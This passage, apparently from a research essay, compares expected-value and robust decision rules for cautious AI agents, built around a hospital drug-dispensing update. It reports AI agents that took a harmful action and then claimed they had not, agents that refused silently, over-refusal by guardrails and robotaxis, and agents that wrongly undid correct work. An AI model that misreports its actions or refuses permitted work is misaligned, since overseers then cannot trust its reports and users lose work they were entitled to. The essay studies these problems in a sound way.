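Silent refusals are also a problem, because a pharmacist who gets no message may assume that the update went through. In *AgentAbstain*, 17.8% of runs on tasks that called for abstention ended with neither the harmful action nor a clear refusal. In another 2.6%, the agent took the action and then claimed it hadn't.

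### Uncertainty about the reward

Formal work on cautious agents started from a problem in reinforcement learning. Designers can't write a reward for situations they haven't imagined. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. Suppose the designer tests a robot on grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. The robot would behave the same in testing whether the reward penalized lava heavily or not at all, so the written reward contains no information about lava.

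The method represents a reward as a list of weights w on the features of a path, such as how much of it crosses grass. It assumes that a designer with true weights w* writes down weights w̃ with probability proportional to

exp(β · w*<sup>T</sup>φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over w*. The robot samples several possible weights w<sub>i</sub> from it and chooses the path with the highest value of

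Σ<sub>s</sub> min<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>φ(s),

where the sum runs over the locations s on the path. At least one sampled reward will probably make lava terrible, so the robot goes around it.

In small grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test maps, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It did so even when it had no lava detector and had to rely on 50 raw numbers describing each cell. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label lava as a target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer the reward from behaviour planned on those labels, which made it harder to judge how uncertain to be. The dispensing agent could mislabel cases in a similar way when it must classify every installation as routine or faulty.

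Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered giving the robot's starting position a value of zero under every sampled reward, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. This assumes that staying put is safe. In the hospital, refusal would score zero, and the score would not count the harm to the patient who needs the new dose. Comparing paths with the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best in their tests, though they expected the best reference point to depend on the situation.

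They also acknowledged that the robot would avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as readily as bad ones. They suggested that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

### Pessimism about unknown worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies worst-case planning to uncertainty about how the world works. The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, gives each a positive prior probability, and updates by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

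The agent can also let a mentor choose. It does this more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and always when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

If the true world and the mentor's policy are among the models, and true rewards never fall below some positive amount, then:

- The agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would.
- The probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero.
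- For any event E that has never happened, the probability that the agent never causes it first is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w(μ<sub>E</sub>).

Here μ<sub>E</sub> is a copy of the true world, except that all reward stops forever once E happens, and w(μ<sub>E</sub>) is its prior probability. The last result also requires that a computer can detect E within certain time and memory limits.

The proof depends on μ<sub>E</sub>, a model that predicts exactly what the true model predicts until E happens. Evidence gathered before E therefore can't favor the true model over μ<sub>E</sub>. If β is high enough, μ<sub>E</sub> probably stays in the set of models that the agent considers. In that case, any policy that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another policy or defers.

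The designers don't need to describe E, or even think of it. This comes closer than any other result discussed so far to solving the missing state problem, because the set of world-models can contain every computable one, including one with a background process that copies dose limits. But nobody can compute with such a set, and Cohen and Hutter offer no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent.

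The required pessimism can also be extreme. If μ<sub>E</sub> has a prior probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Such an agent would take many strange models seriously and would presumably defer for a very long time. It would also avoid doing harmless things for the first time, such as successfully updating an unfamiliar installation, until the mentor had done them. The guarantee doesn't cover events that the mentor causes, so it offers no protection if the engineer would go ahead with the hospital update.

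The agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, heads earns 1 point and tails half a point, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

The guarantee about new events covers the agent's whole lifetime, but the results on reward and deferral apply only in the long run. The 2025 algorithm by Plaut and colleagues, described earlier, does limit how fast regret and the number of questions grow.

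### Limits on the probability of harm

Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and adds a guardrail, a separate check that can block its actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a guardrail could put an upper limit on the probability of harm even when the true theory of the world is unknown.

The guardrail ranks its theories from most to least probable given the data. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm given by any theory it keeps. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The data don't have to be independent draws from one distribution, which matters for an agent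 whose actions affect the data it receives.

Suppose a guardrail for the dispensing agent has two theories. Under the first, which has a probability of 99%, the update has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. Under the second, which has a probability of 1%, harm is certain. The average risk is about 1.1%, so a guardrail that allowed an average risk of up to 5% would permit the update. A guardrail that instead uses α to choose which theories to keep would keep both and block the update at α = 0.005, but drop the pessimistic theory and permit the update at α = 0.02. If the true theory had a prior probability of 1%, a 95% guarantee would require α below 0.0005.

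Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simple game with ten possible actions, in which a reward that was too high caused an explosion and ended the episode. Explosions were frequent with α near 1. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions and rewards were both rare. Values in between performed about as well as averaging the theories. The experiment illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show that the new guardrail improves on it.

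Even when the risk of each action is limited, the total risk over many actions can also be large. When the guardrail allowed a 10% chance of an explosion per action, the agent often died even if the guardrail had access to the true theory. Over the 25 steps of an episode, a 10% chance at each step gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

In 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, developed the idea into a design for a whole system. Its guardrail compares the harm from an action with the harm from abstaining:

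log [P(H | act) / (1 − P(H | act))] − log [P(H | abstain) / (1 − P(H | abstain))],

where H is a specified harmful event. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system abstains and can switch to a fallback that the designers consider safe. Suppose the update has a 1% chance of giving someone a wrong dose and refusing has a 20% chance. The difference is then about −3.2, so this guardrail would permit the update, while the earlier one might block it for exceeding a fixed limit.

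This is an improvement when refusing can do harm. But the comparison depends only on whether H happens, so it treats one wrong dose as being as bad as a hundred unless the designers define separate events for them.

The main theorem in the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that keeps underestimating harm in ways that together allow a disaster. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that this product is small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. They leave open whether the predictor's data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards, which is the main question for the hospital.

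*SAGE* (2026) builds hedging into a guardrail for requests about dangerous subjects such as cyberattacks. The guardrail can answer normally, give a limited safe answer, refuse and point the user elsewhere, or send the case for internal review. It scores each option by its highest expected loss across a set of probability distributions, as maximin expected value does with a credal set.

### Blocking harmless actions

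Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem in the 2024 paper. *G-CARB* (2026) proves that some overcaution is unavoidable when a guardrail can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose a share p of the actions that look alike to the guardrail are harmful, and the guardrail lets through a share q of all these actions. The probability of harm is then pq. To keep this within a limit α, q must be at most α/p, so the guardrail must block at least a share 1 − α/p of the harmless actions among them.

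For example, if 10% of installations with odd table names and an unexplained process have the dangerous mechanism, and the hospital accepts a 1% chance of wrong doses, the agent can update at most 10% of such installations. It must therefore refuse to update at least 90% of the harmless ones. It could update more at the same risk only if it had better information, such as the purpose of the process.

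Even a guardrail with all the relevant information would make some errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm exists that can decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof rules out guardrails that work perfectly for every policy, but it does not establish how often guardrails make mistakes in practice.

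### Robotaxis in a power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis were already designed to treat dark lights as four-way stops, but sometimes request a confirmation check before choosing what to do. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to congestion on some streets.

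Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road after hearing that some were blocking emergency vehicles. Tow-truck operators said they spent hours removing the cars. Waymo paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

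Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage. This is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand and public transport was also reduced. Waymo's account doesn't include how many cars waited or how long the delays lasted, so it is hard to tell how much harm the cars' caution did.

The cars' list of states included a dark traffic light, but the designers seem not to have planned for thousands of dark lights at once. A stop that is safe at the kerb can be dangerous in an intersection, so "stop and ask" was a safe default only if the reply came quickly.

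A backlog can form quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every four hours, and the staff can answer 600 requests an hour. Normally they receive 250 an hour and nobody waits long. If an outage makes each car ask twice an hour, 2,000 requests arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 1,400 an hour. A car that asks at the end of the first hour waits 2 hours and 20 minutes. Each car's request may be sensible by itself, but the calculation behind it assumes that someone is free to answer.

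Stopped cars can also block one another, as some robotaxis did according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The commentary suggests that such a jam may be hard to clear for a system that treats each vehicle as independent.

Copies of one AI agent could have the same problem. Suppose 500 hospitals each use a copy of the dispensing agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of refusing on a given day. If the refusals are independent, an average of five copies refuse per day, and the chance of more than 15 refusing is less than one in 10,000. If the refusals all have the same cause, such as an odd feature in a new update, there is a 1% chance that all 500 copies refuse at once. The average is the same in both cases, but the vendor's support staff could handle five calls much more easily than 500.

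Even so, making every copy bolder is risky because mistakes can be correlated too. If all 500 agents proceed and the update has a hidden danger, every hospital may release wrong doses. A better response is to hedge across the group by updating a few hospitals first and sharing the results with the rest. One engineer's answer could also serve every hospital with the same question.

Waymo's planned fix partly follows this approach. The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had fewer cars. After the outage, it decided to give the whole fleet information about regional power failures so that cars would cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests, but an error in the shared information could affect many cars at once.

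### Developers' rules on caution

Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, that being unhelpful is never trivially "safe" and that the risk of too much caution is as real as the risk of harm. They list probability and severity, including reversibility, among the factors for weighing a possible harm. These factors fit the hospital calculations well.

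OpenAI's guidance for its models, the Model Spec, deals more directly with agents. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. It separately discusses mistakes in carrying out a task the assistant has understood, such as wrong medication dosages. The remedies include controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. In the hospital, this seems to favour the staged trial.

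Models can fall short of such guidance by acting too often or too rarely. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were almost tied for the best overall score in *AgentAbstain*. Gemini passed 90.5% of the tasks on which it should act but only 65.4% of those on which it should abstain. Claude passed 76.5% and 79.0%, respectively. Some of Claude's failures to act may have been mistakes rather than excess caution, and both models now have successors. Still, a company would prefer Claude if it measured only harmful actions and Gemini if it measured only finished tasks.

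Asking unnecessary questions doesn't guarantee safety either. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* found that some agents asked questions even when the evidence already settled everything, yet still acted at their usual rate when a tool had cut off part of the evidence.

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules often don't cover every situation. They favour clear rules when errors would be so severe that predictability is critical. Rules also help when a situation is new in ways the agent hasn't modelled, because an agent relying on judgment can weigh only the dangers it thinks of. A rule that restricts every irreversible action applies even when the agent hasn't imagined what might go wrong.

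*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested such a rule on agents that had done correct work and were then falsely accused of an error. Many undid the work. The researchers added a gate that held back deletions and reversals until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Across two models, this cut the rate of over-correction from 41.9% to 11.9%. Simply telling the agents to find new evidence first cut it almost as much, to 13.2%.

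These are large gains for a simple measure that needs no estimate of uncertainty. The dispensing agent could use a similar gate before it updates every cabinet. But the pharmacist wants the update and has never heard of the copying process, so would probably confirm the update a second time.

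## Comparing expected-value rules with robust rules

The hospital's payoffs are invented, so they can show how the rules differ but not which works better in practice. A few studies have applied both kinds of rule to the same problem. Most concern lakes or the climate, and in all of them the researchers had listed the danger in advance.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, imagined a town that gains from development but pollutes its lake. If pollution passes some threshold, the water turns cloudy, perhaps irreversibly, and nobody knows where the threshold is. They compared maximizing expected utility, the precautionary principle and three robust approaches: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, performing acceptably across a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. These three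 led to similar strategies. They concluded that robust strategies may be preferable when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options to choose from.

A class exercise based on their study, ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), shows how the model works. While the water is clear, the phosphorus in the lake next year is

X<sub>t+1</sub> = 0.2X<sub>t</sub> + b<sub>t</sub> + L<sub>t</sub>,

where X<sub>t</sub> is this year's concentration, b<sub>t</sub> the natural inflow and L<sub>t</sub> the town's pollution. Once X<sub>t</sub> reaches the threshold, the lake recycles another 0.25 units a year. The town gains 1 point per unit of pollution and loses 10 points for each cloudy year. Evidence from nearby lakes suggests a threshold of about 0.8, within a possible range of 0.3 to 0.9.

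The exercise compares the strategy that is optimal if the town fully trusts this evidence with a much more cautious one. These are the average present values over 100 years:

| True threshold | Optimal on the town's evidence | Cautious |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the town that trusts its evidence cuts pollution sharply only after the lake turns cloudy. The instructor could not fully reproduce the original results and read the cautious strategy's settings off a graph, so these figures illustrate the model and are not Lempert and Collins's own.

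Suppose the threshold must be either 0.3 or 0.9. The bolder strategy is 8 points better if the threshold is 0.9 and 293 points worse if it is 0.3, so the town should choose it only if it is more than 97% sure that the threshold is 0.9. This is an expected-value calculation. For any given probabilities, minimizing expected regret leads to the same choice as maximizing expected value, because the best payoff in each state doesn't depend on what the town does. A town that gave the low threshold a 3% probability would therefore choose the cautious strategy without using a robust rule.

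Other work on the lake makes expected utility look worse. *The Lake Problem*, an annotated reading list, summarizes a 2003 finding by Peterson and colleagues that maximizing expected utility can make the lake collapse periodically if the threshold is uncertain. In *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, Singh, Reed and Keller (2015) found that the expected-utility strategy did much worse on every objective when they re-evaluated it under deep uncertainty. But a strategy tuned to one distribution will usually look worse under others, so this result is good evidence against trusting a single distribution but weaker evidence against expected value as a rule.

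The town knows that lakes can turn cloudy, and its range includes the true threshold. It lacks only a reliable probability. None of the strategies was tested against something missing from the model, such as a new pollutant that clouds the water in a different way.

### Climate policy

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applies both info-gap theory and the RAND method to the question of how fast to cut emissions if warming might trigger abrupt climate change. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations, so the choice between them may not matter much to a designer who has already decided to use a robust method. The comparison is less helpful for deciding between a robust method and expected value.

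Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, criticized a draft of the study, which compared four strategies across 2,662 combinations of parameter values. He argued that with so few combinations, the researchers could have scored every strategy in each one instead of searching outward from an estimate. He also objected that nobody could check the results because the draft did not specify the function that scored the strategies. The first criticism seems right for this study, though an agent with many uncertain quantities could not check every combination.

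In a separate 2012 analysis, three of Hall's co-authors used this climate model to examine how much expected performance a planner must give up to improve the worst cases. The possible disaster was the shutdown of a system of Atlantic currents. They scored each policy by

(1 − w) × (average utility) + w × (average utility in the worst 1% of futures),

where w is the weight on the worst cases. With w at 0, which is ordinary expected utility, the best policy cut about 40% of emissions in 2100. With w at 1, it cut about 80%. Policies in between improved the worst cases greatly for a small loss of expected utility, but the last small improvements required a large sacrifice.

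They also examined what would happen if the planner learned in 2075 whether the currents were sensitive to warming. The information hardly changed the policy of the planner who maximized expected utility, whose choices depended little on the currents, or of the most pessimistic planner, who made deep cuts whatever the answer. Planners in between gained the most from learning. An agent that is too pessimistic may likewise have little use for an engineer's answer, because it will refuse either way.

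In the two-state hospital model, the worst 1% of cases all involve the documented fault. Asking instead of proceeding lowers expected value by 1 point but raises the average in those cases from −40 to −3. An agent using the score above would ask if w were between about 3% and 21%. With a higher w, it would run the staged trial, which does better when the documented fault is present but could release a wrong dose. As in the info-gap example, any protection against the unlisted mechanism is accidental.

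In the largest and most recent of these comparisons, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 versions of a climate-economy model from published components. They found the best policy for each version and tested all 100 policies in all 100 versions. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reached zero net emissions in 2050. A policy that maximized expected welfare, with equal probability for each version, reached it nearly thirty years later.

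The difference arises because emitting too much carbon causes far more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tons too much caused about four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst case. Regret was highest in versions in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth.

Attention to the worst case can't explain the whole thirty-year gap, though, because the policy with the lowest average regret also reached zero in 2050. If regret and welfare were in the same units and every version had equal weight, minimizing average regret would be the same as maximizing average welfare. Part of the gap therefore presumably comes from how Rennels and colleagues measured regret or compiled their list of policies. As with the lake, every danger was in at least one of the 100 versions. The study shows what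 a planner might do when experts disagree about which model is right, but not when all the models are missing the same danger.

### Learning agents and a hidden trap

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison to an AI agent's problem. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI safety research in which an agent averages over possibilities as usual when it has grounds for assigning them probabilities. When it has no such grounds, it keeps a set of possibilities without weights and applies maximin expected value.

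In the main experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One pays 1 point 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying lever also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent gave no probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability of either 99% or 1%. These are the results for agents that always chose the lever they rated highest:

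| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The robust agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong starting probability, but no better than one with the right probability. In mostly safe worlds it kept choosing the worse lever, and its median regret was about a hundred times as high. Going by the medians, if more than roughly 6% of worlds were risky, the robust agent would do better overall than the Bayesian agent that started at 1%.

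The Bayesian agent didn't need an accurate probability to avoid disaster. The reported regrets imply that choosing the better-paying lever gains 0.4 points per turn in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. An agent that knew which lever paid more would avoid that lever if it put the probability of a risky world above 4%. An estimate of 5%, far below the true 99%, would still have led to the right choice.

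In another test, the levers' chances of paying could change adversarially within known ranges. The robust agent did better in the worst case than the Bayesian agents, each of which started out certain of one extreme combination of those chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform starting belief would have chosen the same lever as the robust agent.

They developed these agents for worlds that no hypothesis describes exactly, but the experiment with the trap doesn't include such a world, because both kinds of agent had the risky world among their hypotheses from the start. The underlying theory does cover such worlds. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) lets each hypothesis be a set of distributions, from which nature can choose in any way, so the truth only has to fall inside one of the sets. In the hospital, such a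 hypothesis could describe how the database behaves and leave open what happens at the cabinets, but someone would still have to include wrong doses among the possible outcomes.

### The case for keeping probabilities

Expected utility is the default account of rational choice in economics. Heal and Millner (2015) explain that it requires a single probability distribution. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence about climate change does not settle the probabilities, but he still recommends making a best guess at them and maximizing expected value. His advice, quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad, is to "do your best with probabilities and values".

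One argument for this is that people who refuse to settle on a probability can turn down a certain gain. Take someone who applies maximin expected value to Ellsberg's unknown urn and, as in the earlier example, values a $100 bet on either colour at only $30. This person will refuse to pay $40 for a bet on black or $40 for a bet on white. The two bets together cost $80 and pay $100 whatever happens, so this person has given up a certain $20. Anyone with a single probability for black would have bought at least one of the bets.

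The robust bettor can avoid this loss by considering both bets together, since the lowest payoff of the pair is $100. The objection therefore applies mainly to agents that make one choice at a time. It also supports only the requirement to have some consistent set of probabilities, which the two-state model already meets. Theorems that derive probabilities from consistency usually also assume that the agent can rank any two options. Someone with no idea how likely a hidden mechanism is may reasonably reject that assumption.

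The more practical argument is that expected value already recommends caution if the model includes a catch-all with a high enough loss. If the engineer knows the answer, asking is then best in the hospital case across a wide range of probabilities, as it was under minimax regret and maximin expected value. If a rough guess at the probability leads to the same action, the agent hardly needs another theory of choice. The hospital can also correct the guess by comparing it with its records of past updates.

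This seems the strongest practical point in favour of probabilities, because it repairs the two-state model without changing the rule.

### When the choice rests on an arbitrary number

The case against relying on probability estimates is strongest when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of a threshold. Suppose one developer gives the mechanism a probability of 0.05% and another gives it 0.2%. The first developer's agent updates every cabinet and the second's asks the engineer, although neither developer has evidence favoring one figure over the other. Mogensen and Thorstad see this sensitivity as the main worry behind robust methods, because a policy that is optimal under the best guess may be catastrophic in expectation under other probabilities that the evidence allows.

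Someone who follows Broome can reply that a best guess should already include this doubt. If the probability is equally likely to be 0.05% or 1%, the agent should use the average, 0.525%, and ask. This works well when the agent has some reason for the weights it gives the two estimates. Without one, it is choosing the weights arbitrarily instead of the probability.

Robust rules also need arbitrary numbers, such as the highest probability in the set or the required performance. A developer who finds an estimate of 0.2% hard to defend may find an upper limit of 10% easier, because the true probability only has to be below it. But a limit that is too high can prevent the agent from ever finishing its work.

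It therefore makes sense to calculate the threshold first and check whether the plausible probability estimates all fall on the same side of it. If they do, the rules will often agree, and the developer can use whichever is simplest. If they don't, the developer should look for better evidence or a safer action before debating which rule to use.

### The missing track record

A developer might prefer whichever method has worked best in the past. RAND researchers themselves wrote in 2006 that the benefits of robust decision making must be tested empirically. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that such testing is hard for long-term policy, because the methods are recent and the results of the decisions will take decades to appear. Existing studies mostly examine how people use and perceive the tools.

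There is evidence that traditional forecasting methods fail under deep uncertainty. But Mogensen and Thorstad argue that this evidence doesn't favour robust satisficing over other alternatives, including ones not yet invented. They conclude that the appeal of robust satisficing has to come mainly from intuitions about how to choose, although they accept that indirect evidence could also support it.

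Decision rules are easier to test on AI agents. A software update succeeds or fails within hours or days, and a developer can run thousands of updates in a simulator. Robust rules have no track record in this setting yet, but researchers could build one fairly soon. Rare disasters will still be hard to count, and a good record on ordinary updates would be weak evidence about a mechanism that none of them contained.

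### Choosing a policy and choosing an act

Most of the studies above concern people who choose a policy before it takes effect and have time to build models, test many alternatives and argue about the results. Slides by Lempert (2016), for example, describe a RAND analysis that tested strategies against 24,000 possible futures. By contrast, an agent with a pharmacist waiting has one installation to consider and perhaps a few seconds to decide.

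Robust methods are better suited to the earlier stage, when developers can still change the agent's permissions. Developers can also consider all the agent's choices together at that stage, which avoids the mistake of the person who turned down both bets. The agent can then follow the resulting policy at run time without repeating the analysis.

Mogensen and Thorstad draw on a distinction from moral philosophy between a standard for judging choices and a procedure for making them. The distinction removes some of the conflict between the two families of rules. A developer could judge policies by their expected value across all hospitals and find that the best one requires the agent to ask before any irreversible change to an unfamiliar installation. The agent would then follow a cautious rule, justified by its expected value, without estimating the probability of a hidden mechanism each time.

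Singh and colleagues suggest another use for robust analysis before deployment. If no strategy does well enough under deep uncertainty, the problem itself may need reformulating. For the hospital, this could mean giving the agent a way to test updates on an isolated cabinet, which might help more than any change in how it chooses among the original four responses.

### A combined design

The methods can also be combined. Before release, the developer uses scenario discovery to find conditions under which the agent tends to fail, and turns them into triggers. In familiar cases, the agent maximizes expected value using calibrated probabilities. If a trigger applies or a novelty detector flags the installation, the agent switches to a robust rule, such as maximizing the worst-case expected value across all probabilities of the mechanism up to 10%. It then asks the engineer, or runs the staged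 trial if no knowledgeable person is available.

The robust rule adds less to this design than one might expect, because in a flagged case an expected-value rule that assigned the mechanism a 5% probability would choose the same actions. Most of the benefit depends on flagging the right cases.

Suppose the agent faces 10,000 installations, of which 100 have the hidden mechanism. The flag appears on 70 of these and on 5% of the ordinary installations. Compared with asking every time, the agent saves 1 point on each of the 9,405 ordinary installations without a flag, but loses 995 points on each of the 30 mechanisms it misses, or 29,850 points in all. The combined design is therefore much worse than asking every time.

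With these payoffs, the design can afford to miss only about nine mechanisms in 10,000 updates, almost regardless of how many there are:

| Installations with the mechanism, per 10,000 | Share the flag must catch to beat always asking |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | about 5% |
| 20 | about 52% |
| 100 | about 91% |
| 500 | about 98% |

A weak detector is good enough if hidden mechanisms are very rare, but it must be very good if they are more common. The image classifiers described earlier failed to flag most novel images. A detector for software might do better, but the developer can test it only on mechanisms that someone has already thought of.

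Limiting the damage would make the design less dependent on the flag. If the agent's permissions capped the loss from a full update at 100 points and the other payoffs stayed the same, the design could tolerate missing about 99 mechanisms in 10,000 updates instead of nine. The always-ask policy also looks better here than it would in practice, because this comparison assumes that the engineer always knows the answer and has time for 10,000 questions.

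### A fair experiment

A fair comparison would give every agent the same underlying model, tools and information, and change only the decision rule. The developers of each agent would get the same past records, simulator and amount of time. One agent would use expected value with the listed states, and another would add a catch-all state for anything not listed. Others would use a robust rule, triggers from scenario discovery, or the combined design. The catch-all matters because a robust rule could easily beat an expected-value rule that leaves out unlisted possibilities.

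After the developers had finalized their agents, a separate team would write the hidden mechanisms. Only some would leave traces that an agent could notice. The team would also include emergencies in which refusing does harm, and harmless oddities so that an agent couldn't succeed by treating everything strange as dangerous. Some of the engineers available for questions would not know the answer.

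The comparison would also need agents that always proceed, always ask, or ask at random. The random agent is especially important because a rule may do well just by asking more often. Researchers could adjust each agent to ask equally often and see which one chose the right moments to ask.

Researchers comparing expected-value rules with robust rules would have to choose the measures of success in advance, because the choice can determine which rule does better. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compares decisions that treat estimated probabilities as correct with decisions that allow for error in them. The best setting of its robustness parameter was 0.36 when judged by the worst outcome but 0.1 when judged by maximum regret. For AI agents, researchers should report the average payoff, the worst 1% of outcomes, the number of tasks completed and the number of questions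 asked, with hidden mechanisms occurring at several frequencies.

The experiment would need about 2,300 independent runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between disaster rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level. The separate team would need to invent many different hidden mechanisms, because an agent that misses one mechanism once will probably miss it every time, so repeating it 2,300 times would not be enough. Inventing the mechanisms would probably be the hardest part of the work.
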